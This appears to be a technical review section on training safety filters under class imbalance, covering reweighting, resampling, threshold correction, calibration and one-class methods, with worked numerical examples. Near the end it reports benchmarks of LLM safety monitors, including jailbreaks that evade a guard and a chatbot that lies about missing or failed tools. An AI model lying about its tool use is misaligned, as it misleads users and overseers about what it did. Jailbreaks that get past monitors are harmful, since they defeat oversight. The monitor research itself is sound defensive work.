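Rebalancing doesn't make the scores reliable as probabilities either. When Lyu and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities in simulations with the best τ, the probabilities were more inflated the rarer the unsafe class was. A developer therefore needs to check these probabilities before applying a cut-off based on the harm of each kind of error, such as refusing anything with a 1% chance of being unsafe.

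### When correction is unnecessary, essential or useless

Lyu and colleagues also analysed extreme imbalance, in which the unsafe share shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Their conditions come down to comparing the signal with d/k, the number of dimensions per unsafe training example, where k is the number of such examples:

- If |μ|² is well above d/k, both error rates tend to zero without any correction.
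- If |μ|² is well below d/k but |μ|⁴ is well above it, correction is essential. Without it the miss rate tends to 100%. With a suitable margin ratio, both error rates tend to zero.
- If |μ|⁴ is well below d/k, the average of the two error rates stays near 50% whatever the margin ratio.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are d = 10,000 dimensions, k = 100 unsafe examples, and so many safe ones that their average is known exactly. The true averages are −μ for safe inputs and μ for unsafe ones. An input's score measures how far it lies along the line from the average safe training example to the average unsafe one. Each unsafe training example makes up a hundredth of its class's average, so its own noise raises its score by about d/k, or 100. Unsafe *training* examples therefore score 2|μ|² + 100 on average, while new unsafe inputs average 2|μ|² and safe inputs average −2|μ|².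 The midpoint between the two training averages is 50 whatever the value of μ, but the threshold that gives equal error rates on new inputs is 0.

| Signal strength | Average score of a new unsafe input | Misses at threshold 50 | Misses and false alarms at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 450 | almost none | almost none |
| 4 | 32 | 92% | 0.6% each |
| 1 | 2 | almost all | 42% each |

In the middle row, the developer would see no training errors and almost no false alarms while the filter accepted nine in ten unsafe inputs. The error is almost entirely in the boundary's offset, and a few held-out unsafe examples would reveal it. In the bottom row, noise dominates the learned direction itself. Someone who knew the true direction could get both error rates down to 16%, so the features contain the necessary information, but 100 examples are too few to find it.

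### Adjustments that do nothing, shift or rotate

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, study a more extreme case, in which the number of examples stays fixed and the number of dimensions grows without limit. Every training example then has an influence on the boundary that depends only on its class. If the classifier has no offset term, the learned direction is the sum of the unsafe examples minus the sum of the safe ones. With k unsafe and N safe examples and a signal strength s, defined so that the problem stays equally hard as dimensions grow, the miss rate is

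Φ(−s√k / √(1 + N/k))

With s = 1 and ten examples of each class, this is 1.3%. It rises to 17% with 100 safe examples and 38% with 1,000. Adding safe examples makes the filter worse because a sum over 1,000 safe examples contains far more noise than a sum over ten unsafe ones. If the classifier does learn an offset by ordinary training, the filter is even worse, and its miss rate tends to 100%, much as in the middle row above.

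Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss to help rare classes. With two classes and unlimited training, some of them have no effect on the boundary at all:

| Adjustment | Effect on a two-class boundary |
|---|---|
| Logit adjustment during training: add a constant to each class's score, based on its size | None |
| Class-dependent temperature: divide each class's score by its own constant | None |
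| Logit adjustment after training | Shifts it |
| Margin adjustment, with a free offset | Shifts it |
| Margin adjustment, with no offset | Rotates it |

Adding a constant to the scores fails because the scores grow without limit while the constant stays fixed. Rescaling the weight vectors fails because, with two classes, the vectors end up pointing in exactly opposite directions, so changing their lengths doesn't move the boundary. Lyu and colleagues proved that margin adjustment, which is the same idea as margin rebalancing, only shifts the boundary without turning it when the model has a free offset. Without a free offset, the boundary must pass through a fixed point, so it has to turn to give the unsafe class more room.

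Turning the boundary can greatly reduce misses. In the example with ten unsafe and 1,000 safe examples, the best margin adjustment without an offset replaces the two sums with averages, and the miss rate falls from 38% to 0.08%. Shifting the threshold of the original, unrotated boundary leaves even fewer errors, almost none. Mor and Carmon prove that the shift is at least as good whenever the classes have equally strong signals. Shifting the threshold works so well here because 1,000 examples give a very precise estimate of the safe class, so the filter can refuse an input for not resembling it. This depends on the model's assumption that each class has its own signal, unrelated to the others'. When rarer classes had the stronger signals, margin adjustment usually did better than shifting the threshold.

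With three or more classes, class-dependent temperature does change the boundary, but Mor and Carmon construct cases in which it leaves the worst class with an error near 50%, while margin adjustment brings that error near zero. Their experiments with fixed image features, using 500 examples of the most common class and five of the rarest, largely matched their predictions. When they retrained the whole network, the predictions held only partly, and class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment. They suggest that this is because real training stops long before the limit and because a network that is still learning changes its features as well as its boundary.

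### Training that stops early

Stopping training early can make a filter more permissive than the maximum-margin boundary. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on data with 60 common examples for every rare one. Accuracy on the rare class fell to zero at the start and recovered only late in training.

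Each training step combines a pull from the common class and a pull from the rare class. A small step improves the fit to the rare class only if

1 + C cos α > 0

where α is the angle between the two pulls and C is the strength of the common pull divided by that of the rare one. Early on, C is roughly the class ratio. At 60 to 1, the angle has to be below about 91 degrees, so almost any conflict between the classes makes the fit to the rare class worse. The rare class starts to gain once the network fits the common class well enough for its pull to fade. Francazi and colleagues found that giving the two pulls equal strength prevents the initial drop if every step uses all the data. With small random batches it isn't enough, because the few rare examples in a batch give an unreliable direction.

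### What happens to the features

In *Adjusting Decision Boundary for Class Imbalanced Learning*, Kim and Kim (2019) trained image classifiers on ten classes with very different numbers of examples. The last layer of such a network has one weight vector per class, and an input goes to the class whose vector gives it the highest score. In their networks, rarer classes ended up with shorter vectors. The boundary between two classes lies closer to the shorter vector. If the vectors are at right angles and one is twice as long as the other, the boundary is 63 degrees from the long one and 27 degrees from the short one.

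The features were also less reliable for rare classes. New images from a rare class were more spread out than those from a common one. For the rarest class, the centre of the new images was nearly 40 degrees from the centre of the training images, in a space where two feature vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart. The rare class therefore needed a larger region than the common classes, but its region was smaller. Lengthening the rare classes' vectors after training improved accuracy so much that Kim and Kim concluded the features were already good and the boundary was the main problem. But lengthening a vector can't turn it towards the new examples, so some of the shape error must remain.

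When several classes are rare, their weight vectors can also merge. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted this from a simplified model of a network's last layers, confirmed it in experiments and named it "minority collapse". Thorough training spreads the vectors as far apart as possible when all classes have the same number of examples, but if a few classes are large and several are small, the small classes' vectors become identical once the ratio of large to small class size is high enough.

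This may not be a serious problem for a safety filter. If the vectors for guns and explosives merge, the filter can no longer tell them apart, but it can still refuse both. Merging does harm when the filter should treat the rare classes differently, for example by accepting mild violations and refusing severe ones. These results describe how a network arranges its training examples, and Mor and Carmon note that nobody has yet found a direct link between this arrangement and accuracy on new inputs.

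In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging the loss within each class and then across classes restores the even spread. This seems to conflict with Mor and Carmon, who report that reweighting classes has little effect on models that fit all their training data. The results differ because Li and colleagues fix the lengths of the weight and feature vectors, so the scores can't grow without limit and reweighting keeps its effect throughout training.

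Li and colleagues also consider classes that have a weight vector but no training examples, such as a category that a developer adds for a kind of harm nobody has observed yet. At the minimum of the loss, all such classes have the same weight vector, which is at right angles to the vectors of the known classes. The network has therefore learned nothing that would help it recognise the new harm.

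## Can reweighting, resampling or moving the threshold correct the boundary?

A developer whose filter misses too many unsafe inputs can try three remedies that don't require collecting new data. *Reweighting* multiplies the loss on every unsafe training example by a fixed number, so that an error on one counts as several. *Resampling* changes the training set by discarding safe examples at random (undersampling) or adding unsafe ones (oversampling). The added examples can be copies of existing ones or, as in the popular method SMOTE, new points interpolated between them. *Moving the threshold* changes only the score at which the filter starts to refuse, not how it is trained.

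### Why the remedies often do the same thing

Fifty copies of every unsafe example add up to the same total loss as one copy with a weight of 50, so both lead to the same fit. The link to the threshold comes from Bayes' rule. Let π be the prevalence, and let f_unsafe(x) and f_safe(x) measure how common inputs like x are within each class. Then

ln(odds that x is unsafe) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(f_unsafe(x) / f_safe(x))

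Random copying or discarding changes π but not the last term. If the prevalence is π_train in training and π_use in use, the log-odds of every input are off by the same amount:

shift = ln(π_train / (1 − π_train)) − ln(π_use / (1 − π_use))

An equal shift can't change the order of the inputs, so moving the threshold by the same amount cancels it. The probabilities need a correction of the same size. For an input with probability p, it is

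corrected p = p r / (p r + (1 − p) s), where r = π_use / π_train and s = (1 − π_use) / (1 − π_train)

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives this form of the correction, which dates back to work from the early 2000s. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a similar correction for medical models trained on artificially balanced data.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 training examples are unsafe, and a developer discards 98,000 of the 99,000 safe ones to reach 50%. The shift is ln 99, about 4.6, with r = 0.02 and s = 1.98:

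| Probability from the balanced model | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

A filter that refuses requests with at least a 50% probability of being unsafe on the balanced scale therefore refuses at 1% on the real one. That threshold is optimal if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so anyone who balances the classes is choosing that weighting, even if unintentionally.

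A developer can also choose the ratio openly, by giving unsafe examples a weight of w = C_miss / C_fa. For an input whose true probability is p, the logistic loss is then lowest at the value of q that minimises

−w p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Suppose training weights each unsafe example by w = C_miss / C_fa, the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. The model's predicted odds that an example is unsafe are then w times the true odds. Its predicted probability exceeds 50% exactly when the true probability p exceeds 1/(1 + w), which equals C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss). A developer could have applied that same cut-off to an unweighted model. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the true log-odds and that there is enough data to fit it.

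### The case for leaving the data alone

A model is *calibrated* if about 10% of the inputs it gives a 10% probability of being unsafe are unsafe, and likewise for every other probability. If a model is already calibrated, resampling seems to add nothing. In the best-known test of this, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. With a cut-off of 50%, an ordinary logistic regression caught 31% of the malignant tumours and cleared 96% of the benign ones. When they either lowered the cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, or balanced the data and kept the 50% cut-off, the models caught 69–75% of the malignant tumours and cleared 74–78% of the benign ones.

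Ranking hardly changed. Its usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a random malignant tumour scores higher than a random benign one. The average AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 however the data were adjusted.

The probabilities did rise, by about as much as the formula predicts. The training set had 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones, so balancing should raise the log-odds of malignancy by ln(2,177/518), or 1.44. The measured rise was between 1.32 and 1.50. In simulations with 1% of cases positive, where the formula gives 4.6, the median rise was at least 4.5 for every balancing method. Adjusting the intercept alone removed nearly all of this shift. SMOTE also made the probabilities too extreme, which adjusting the intercept can't fix.

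*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, using tree ensembles and neural networks as well as linear models. Balancing lowered AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and made the probabilities less accurate. Phelps and colleagues know of no study in which a classifier still ignored the rare class after the threshold was set to suit that class's prevalence. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) also concludes that tuning the threshold shifts the balance between the two kinds of error just as resampling does, without making the probabilities less accurate. Popular measures such as recall, the share of rare cases caught, improve with that shift. A comparison that uses a 50% threshold for both models will therefore show a gain from resampling that lowering the threshold alone would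 have produced.

This is good evidence for medical risk models, which typically have far more patients than predictors, but much weaker evidence for image or text filters with thousands of features and a few dozen unsafe examples. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues call for tests on other algorithms and on events rarer than 1%.

### When the threshold isn't enough

If unsafe inputs score lower than most safe ones, as the plastic explosives at the airport did, no threshold separates them. In *Learning Confidence Bounds for Classification with Imbalanced Data*, Clifford, Erskine and colleagues (2024) move only the offset of a trained classifier. They report that this works best when the classifier's features already nearly separate the classes, and advise retraining with cost weights when the features are poor.

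If the model is too simple to represent the true log-odds, retraining with weights can help because it can rotate the boundary as well as shift it. In the earlier example of two clusters at right angles, unweighted logistic regression could catch the smaller cluster only by refusing a third of safe inputs. If the unsafe examples get the same total weight as the safe ones, the unsafe examples with low predicted probabilities regain their extra influence, and the slopes in the two directions become nearly equal. The filter can then refuse both clusters while refusing only about 0.3% of safe inputs. Each cluster in that example is a single point, so the gain on real, spread-out data would probably be smaller. In the clinical studies, AUCs stayed nearly constant, which suggests that weights rarely rotated the boundary much there.

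A developer may also have too few unsafe examples to tell where the threshold should go. Searching for it on held-out data then becomes unreliable. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared 45 tasks and found that threshold tuning helped less when there were more than 100 safe examples for each unsafe one, plausibly for this reason. Calculating the threshold from how bad each kind of error is avoids the search, but it requires calibrated probabilities, and checking calibration also takes unsafe examples.

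Clifford and colleagues try to correct the boundary without held-out examples. If a class has N training examples, the chance that the next one falls further from the class centre than all of them is 1/(N + 1). That is about 9% for ten unsafe examples and 0.01% for 10,000 safe ones. Their method estimates how far each class might extend, then divides the gap between the classes based on those estimates. At 50% confidence, it allows the unsafe class to extend twice as far as its ten examples do, and the safe class only 3% further than its 10,000.

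The bounds are loose, though. In the earlier example, with 10,000 safe examples whose scores centre on 0 and 10 unsafe examples whose scores centre on 6, the two estimated ranges overlap on typical samples even at the lowest confidence the formula allows. The method would first have to set the outermost examples aside.

When a model fits its training data perfectly, reweighting may have no effect on the boundary. Duplicating examples doesn't move a maximum-margin boundary, and margin rebalancing can move it only within the gap between the nearest safe and unsafe training examples. Undersampling can still move it by removing the safe examples closest to the gap.

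Repairing the probabilities is also harder when a model separates its training data perfectly. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues fitted their corrected intercepts on the training data, which failed in one scenario. Undersampling had left about 25 examples of each class for 24 predictors, so few that plain logistic regression could separate the classes perfectly. Moving the threshold still works on such a model, but only if the developer chooses it using held-out examples.

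### What resampling does to tree ensembles

Liu measured the damage to probabilities in random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. The measure was expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bands and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of rare cases. Zero is perfect. These are the averages over both methods:

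| Common examples per rare one | Rare examples | No resampling | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 268 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| 2.3 | 300 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.181 |
| 2.4 | 1,586 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| 3.2 | 1,915 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| 70 | 34 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.395 |

Undersampling did more harm than SMOTE on every data set, and by far the most on the most imbalanced one. The evidence that the harm rises steeply with imbalance comes from that one data set, which has 34 rare examples, but the prevalence formula also predicts a steep rise.

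Liu attributes the calibration error of 0.395 mainly to the tiny training set that undersampling left, because a balanced random subsample of the same size, about 50 examples, gave 0.397. But drawing a balanced random subsample is also undersampling, so this control can't separate the effect of the small training set from the effect of the shift in prevalence. The shift in prevalence is large enough to explain the result. A model that had learned nothing from balanced data would give every input a probability of about 50%, and since 1.4% of inputs are in the rare class, its calibration error would be about 0.49.

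Liu cites earlier work by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues for the claim that the analytic correction repairs undersampling, but tested the correction only on gradient boosting with SMOTE. In that test, the correction raised the average error from 0.090 to 0.096 and more than doubled it on one data set. According to Liu, this happened because interpolation changes what the unsafe examples look like as well as how many there are, so the last term of the formula changes too.

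The table suggests a further reason, which is that SMOTE may not produce the full shift that the correction removes. At 70 to 1, SMOTE raised the error by only 0.011, whereas a full shift in prevalence would have raised it by about as much as undersampling did, 0.39. Tree ensembles can draw tight regions around the interpolated points and give nearly all other inputs a probability close to zero, in which case most of the shift never happens. Logistic regression can't do this, and in the ovarian data SMOTE shifted its log-odds by 1.32, close to the full 1.44.

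Whatever the cause, a developer can estimate the right adjustment from held-out data. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression fits any rising curve. In Liu's results, Platt scaling cut the average error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. The untouched models had an average error of 0.052, but Liu didn't recalibrate them, so the comparison doesn't show that SMOTE helped. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not fully repair models trained on balanced data.

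### How much to resample

Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring balance*, worked out how far a developer who resamples should go, for linear support vector machines with many dimensions and a comparable number of examples. They compared ways of reaching equal class sizes. With 100 unsafe examples and 10,000 safe ones, full undersampling keeps 100 safe examples. Full oversampling keeps all 10,000 and counts each unsafe example 100 times. A half-and-half mix keeps 5,050 and counts each unsafe example 50.5 times.

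Full undersampling gave lower balanced accuracy than the alternatives in every case tested, because it throws information away. Full oversampling did best when the imbalance was mild, and a mixture of the two did best when it was severe. The best mixture also depends on the size of the data set, how similar the classes are and how wide a margin the classifier is required to have. A wide margin raises the best achievable accuracy but makes the classifier close to random unless the classes are almost equal in size.

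In their solution, imbalance mostly affects the offset, so AUC, which ignores the offset, barely changes. This agrees with the clinical results. Loffredo and colleagues compared the training sets at each classifier's own threshold, so they did not show that the best mixture beats training on all the data and then moving the threshold.

Equal class sizes aren't always the best target. Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, analyse a single round cloud of inputs in which everything beyond a plane is unsafe. Unsafe inputs are rarer when the plane is further from the centre. In this model, training at the natural prevalence never gave the best direction or offset of the boundary. The best share of unsafe examples in the training data was generally above or below 50%, depending on the amount of data, the natural prevalence and the noise in training.

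Unsafe examples lie close to the plane, so each one narrows down the plane's position more than a typical safe example does, which favours having more of them. But with too few safe examples, the space just inside the plane is empty and many wrong planes fit the data equally well. Noise makes strong imbalance worse, because very many planes accept everything with only a few errors, and a noisy learner tends to end up at one of them.

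Here, unlike in the clinical data, the class ratio does change the boundary's direction. Pezzicoli and colleagues say their results cover both reweighting and resampling. In the model, though, a higher unsafe share means more newly drawn unsafe examples, with the total held fixed. This fits a developer who can collect more unsafe examples better than one who copies the same ten. *Data Balancing Strategies* (Yousefimehr, Ghatee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116 studies in detail and concluded that the best balancing method depends on the data, the classifier and the metric.

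### When the boundary ends up too strict

Even without rebalancing, decision trees that split until every branch is pure can predict the rare class too often, and Phelps and colleagues proved this for a simple case. Suppose one of n examples is unsafe, chosen at random, and none of the m features has anything to do with it. If the tree makes all its splits on a single feature, the share of inputs it refuses is on average

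[3 − ((n − 2)/n)^m] / (2(n + 1))

With two or more features and more than two examples, the share refused is larger than the true unsafe share, 1/n. This is because the tree prefers a feature on which the unsafe example has the highest or lowest value, since one split then isolates it, and the refused region runs from that split to the end of the range. With ten examples and two features, the formula gives 7% too many refusals, and ordinary trees, which can split on both features, gave 18% too many in simulation. With 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 and 15 features, the excess was 29%.

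Limiting tree depth can remove the bias. In a simulation where two of ten features mattered, fully grown trees overestimated the unsafe share by 10%, while trees of depth two underestimated it by 1%. Averaging many fully grown trees, as a random forest does, doesn't help because they are all biased in the same direction.

This shows that learners don't always neglect the rare class, but the effect is small. Overestimating a prevalence of 1% by 29% raises the log-odds by about 0.26, whereas balancing the data raises them by 4.6. Also, a tree that refuses too many inputs can still miss nearly all the unsafe ones. In the simulation with 100 unsafe examples among 10,000, the features carry no information, so the tree refuses safe and unsafe inputs at the same rate, about 1.3%, and misses almost 99% of the unsafe ones.

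Rebalancing without correction has a much larger effect. When 1% of bags contain weapons, a scanner trained on balanced data makes 6,681 errors per 100,000 bags, nearly all of them false alarms. The accuracy-optimal scanner, which is the best choice if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, makes 633.

Developers can also correct for rarity twice. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a developer balances the training data, which already builds in that ratio, then also refuses everything with a predicted probability above 1%. The scanner's threshold falls from 1.5 to about −0.03. It misses only about one weapon in 800, but the officer has to open 51% of harmless bags. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 99, the total harm is about 50,900 per 100,000 bags. That is the same as for the threshold that maximizes accuracy, which ignores the difference in harm. Van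 den Goorbergh and colleagues saw this effect in their ovarian data, where the models trained on balanced data did more harm than treating nobody when used with a cut-off of 30% or more, by a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary ones.

### How little the best classifier may save

Even with the right threshold and a perfectly estimated model, there may be little left to gain. Drummond and Holte measure a classifier by how much of the cost it removes compared with a trivial rule that always gives the cheaper answer, such as accepting everything. For the scanner, with both kinds of error equally costly, the best possible threshold saves this much:

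| Harmless bags per weapon | Share of the trivial rule's cost saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 9 | 66% |
| 99 | 37% |
| 999 | 14% |
| 9,999 | 3% |

Drummond and Holte found the same decline for other pairs of bell curves. A classifier that saved 80% with equal class sizes saved less than half at about 10 to 1 and less than a quarter at about 50 to 1. The decline was worse for distributions with heavier tails. Among the shapes they tried, the saving stayed constant only for overlapping uniform distributions.

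Learned classifiers can do worse than the trivial rule. On a hepatitis data set, a standard decision-tree program did worse than the rule when positive cases made up roughly their real share, 20%. On a much easier set of voting records, it did worse only when the imbalance exceeded about 100 to 1. Drummond and Holte attribute this partly to the algorithm and partly to noise in the data that no algorithm could remove. The limit comes from overlap between the classes, so it doesn't apply where large regions of the input space contain only one class. They leave readers to judge how often that happens.

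A high cost for misses restores the saving, because only the product of cost and prevalence matters. If one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, and a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the scanner again saves 87% of the cost, and the officer opens about 700 harmless bags for every weapon found. But Drummond and Holte warn against using costs just to cancel out imbalance, because the harm has to exist in the application.

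## Can a boundary be drawn from safe examples alone?

A developer with 10,000 safe examples and ten unsafe ones could set the ten aside and use a *one-class method*, which trains a filter on the safe examples alone to refuse whatever differs enough from them. Robot builders often work this way because they have many recordings of successful runs and few of failures. People commonly believe that such boundaries are conservative, since the filter refuses anything unfamiliar.

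In its ideal form, the method uses f_safe(x), which measures how common inputs like x are among safe ones. The filter refuses x if f_safe(x) is below a threshold, which the developer sets so that the filter refuses a chosen share of safe inputs, say 1%. The accepted region is a *density level set*, the smallest region that holds the other 99%.

The best score ranks inputs by f_unsafe(x) / f_safe(x), according to the log-odds formula in the previous section. A one-class method estimates only the denominator. Ranking by the denominator alone gives the right order if f_unsafe is constant, meaning that unsafe inputs are spread evenly across the input space, but real unsafe inputs rarely are.

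### Enclosing the safe examples

The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 2001, approximates a level set without estimating the density at every point. It maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a feature space, then looks for a flat boundary that separates the safe examples from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. In the notation of *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine* (2016), training on n safe examples minimises

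½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i

subject to ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The vector w sets the boundary's orientation, and ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ is the score of x. Unlike earlier scores, this one is higher for inputs that look safer, and the filter refuses inputs that score below ρ. The slack ξ_i is how far the score of training example i falls below ρ.

The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, sets the price of leaving safe examples outside. With the usual choice of Φ, the score of x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), where γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). Examples inside the boundary have zero weight, and examples outside it have the maximum. At most νn examples can have the maximum weight, so the filter refuses at most a share ν of its training examples. With 10,000 examples and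 ν = 0.01, that is at most 100. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) adds that the share refused approaches ν as the sample grows, so a developer who wants to accept 99% of safe inputs can set ν to 0.01. (Conformal calibration can turn such a target into a bound on the false alarm rate.)

*Support vector data description* instead draws the smallest ball around the safe examples. It minimises R² + C Σ ξ_i, where R is the radius, while keeping the squared distance from each Φ(x_i) to the centre at most R² + ξ_i. *Generalized Reference Kernel for One-class Classification* (2022) explains that examples inside the ball again have zero weight, and those outside it have the maximum, C. With the similarity above, every Φ(x) is the same distance from the origin, so the two methods draw the same boundary. According to *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*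 (2010), ν corresponds to 1/(nC).

The deep version trains a neural network to map safe examples close to a fixed centre, then scores each input by its distance from that centre. A low training loss is weak evidence that the network can tell safe inputs from unsafe ones, because a network that mapped every input to the centre would have zero loss.

### Choosing the false alarm rate leaves the miss rate open

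None of these objectives contains a term for misses. Suppose safe inputs form a round cloud in two dimensions, centred on (0, 0) with standard deviation 1 in each direction. The smallest region that holds 99% of them is a circle of radius 3.03. Now add unsafe inputs in a second cloud of the same size. The last column shows a straight boundary drawn by someone who knows in which direction the unsafe cloud lies:

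| Distance to the unsafe cloud | Misses, circle with 1% false alarms | Misses, circle with 10% false alarms | Misses, known direction with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| 1 | 96% | 78% | 91% |

The circle with 1% false alarms is the same in all three rows, but its miss rate ranges from 0.1% to 96%. The developer could not have predicted the miss rate from the safe examples.

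A boundary that ignores the direction misses more unsafe inputs as dimensions are added. In 100 dimensions, safe inputs vary in 100 ways, so a shift of 3 in one of them barely changes the distance from the centre. The ball that holds 99% of safe inputs then misses about 95% of unsafe inputs at distance 3, while the straight boundary still misses only 25%. In practice, though, nobody knows the direction, and Lyu and colleagues showed that an estimate from a handful of unsafe examples can be badly wrong in high dimensions.

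### A small example of each error

One-class boundaries are believed to be conservative, and for unfamiliar safe inputs they are. Suppose 5% of the safe inputs reaching the filter with the circle of radius 3.03 are of a new kind, in a similar cloud centred on (0, 6). The filter refuses 99.9% of these new inputs, which raises the overall false alarm rate from 1% to about 6%. A circle wide enough to accept them would also accept nearly all unsafe inputs at distance 6 in every other direction.

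The opposite error needs two kinds of safe input. Suppose there is one cloud of safe inputs at (−4, 0), an equal one at (4, 0), and a tight group of unsafe inputs at (0, 0). A single circle around the safe data is centred on the unsafe inputs, so they are rated the safest. A smaller circle would exclude safe inputs first and never the unsafe ones. The error comes from the boundary's shape, because two circles of radius 3.03, one around each cloud, would accept 99% of safe inputs and leave the gap between them outside.

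A one-class support vector machine can draw two separate regions if similarity fades quickly enough with distance, but the regions merge if it fades slowly. *Adaptive kernel-density approach for imbalanced binary classification* (Nishimura, Sakumura and Ikeda, 2025) reports such a merger in a test with 100 points in two dimensions, 90 of them from the common class. The one-class support vector machine joined two separate common regions and included space where there were no common examples. In another test, where the rare class lay in small pockets within the common one, it drew the least suitable boundary of all the methods compared.

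Safe examples alone can't determine how quickly similarity should decrease with distance from a known safe input. A gap between examples might contain unsafe inputs, or a kind of safe input that nobody has sampled yet. If a developer treats the gaps as unsafe, the system will refuse more unfamiliar safe inputs, but treating them as safe will let more unsafe inputs through.

### Both errors in one monitor

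Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured both errors in monitors that read a chatbot's conversations. They trained a guard model on safe and unsafe conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of its training data. They also added one of two detectors to its score. The first fits a bell curve to the guard's internal activations on safe conversations and measures how far a new conversation lies from it. The second measures *perplexity*, which is how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. These are combined monitors, so they test the one-class idea as a supplement. Each threshold allowed 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations:

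| | Guard alone | With distance | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Swahili conversations refused | 0% | 98.4% | 10.9% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Insecure code caught | 0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools caught | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Average caught, all seven kinds | 38.8% | 44.8% | 43.1% |

The monitor with the distance detector refused nearly all harmless Swahili and accepted nearly all insecure code, so neither "conservative" nor "permissive" describes it overall. Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the Swahili refusals to 7.6% and left the average catch rate at 44.8%.

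The second error is harder to fix. When a chatbot lies about a tool, only a few words in the conversation are unusual, and averaging perplexity over the whole text hides them. The distance detector depends on features the guard learned for a narrower task. Feng and colleagues suggest that such features can lose distinctions the training data didn't require.

### What a ranking can show

A common measure for these methods is AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC in the ovarian tumour study. It is the probability that a random unsafe input is scored as more dangerous than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of where the threshold is set.

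Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) achieved the strongest results for learning from safe text alone in *Trust The Typical*. They took about 40,000 harmless prompts, described each by its position relative to its neighbours in three embedding models, and fitted a one-class support vector machine to those descriptions. On six collections of toxic text, AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99. On one of them, OffensEval, the filter refused 2% of safe texts at a threshold that caught 95% of toxic texts, compared with 75% for DuoGuard, a specialised safety model.

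However, the safe and harmful test texts came from different sources. The safe ones were instructions to a chatbot, while many of the toxic ones were social media posts or comments, so a detector could do well by telling posts from instructions. The same problem affects their finding that AUROC stayed nearly constant across 14 languages. The safe texts were in English, so a detector that refused everything in another language would also have scored well. Feng's Swahili result shows that this can happen.

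The filter performed worse where safe and harmful texts looked more alike. AUROC was 0.61 and 0.58 on two sets of harmful prompts, BeaverTails and XSTest. It was about 0.5 when the safe and harmful texts were preferred and rejected replies from the same collection, which often differed by little more than phrasing. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this last result to the safe examples, which contained a lot of profanity. The filter did reach 0.98 on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking study questions. The researchers recommend combining the filter with a method that reasons about intent for cases near the boundary.

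### Training data that are almost all safe

Developers often have unlabelled logs that they know are mostly safe. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what language models can learn from such data. The inputs were sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and the training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Some methods prompted a model with examples that it had labelled itself. Others fitted a *probe*, a linear score computed from the model's activations. One kind of probe is fitted so that "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get confident, opposite scores. These aren't strictly one-class methods, because they don't assume that the training examples are safe.

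When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no method that used the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Unsupervised training doesn't determine which end of a probe's scale means "malicious", so Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher AUROC, which favored the unsupervised probes.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 is a poor filter. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of safe sequences misses about 91% of malicious ones. A threshold that catches 95% of malicious sequences also flags about 76% of safe ones.

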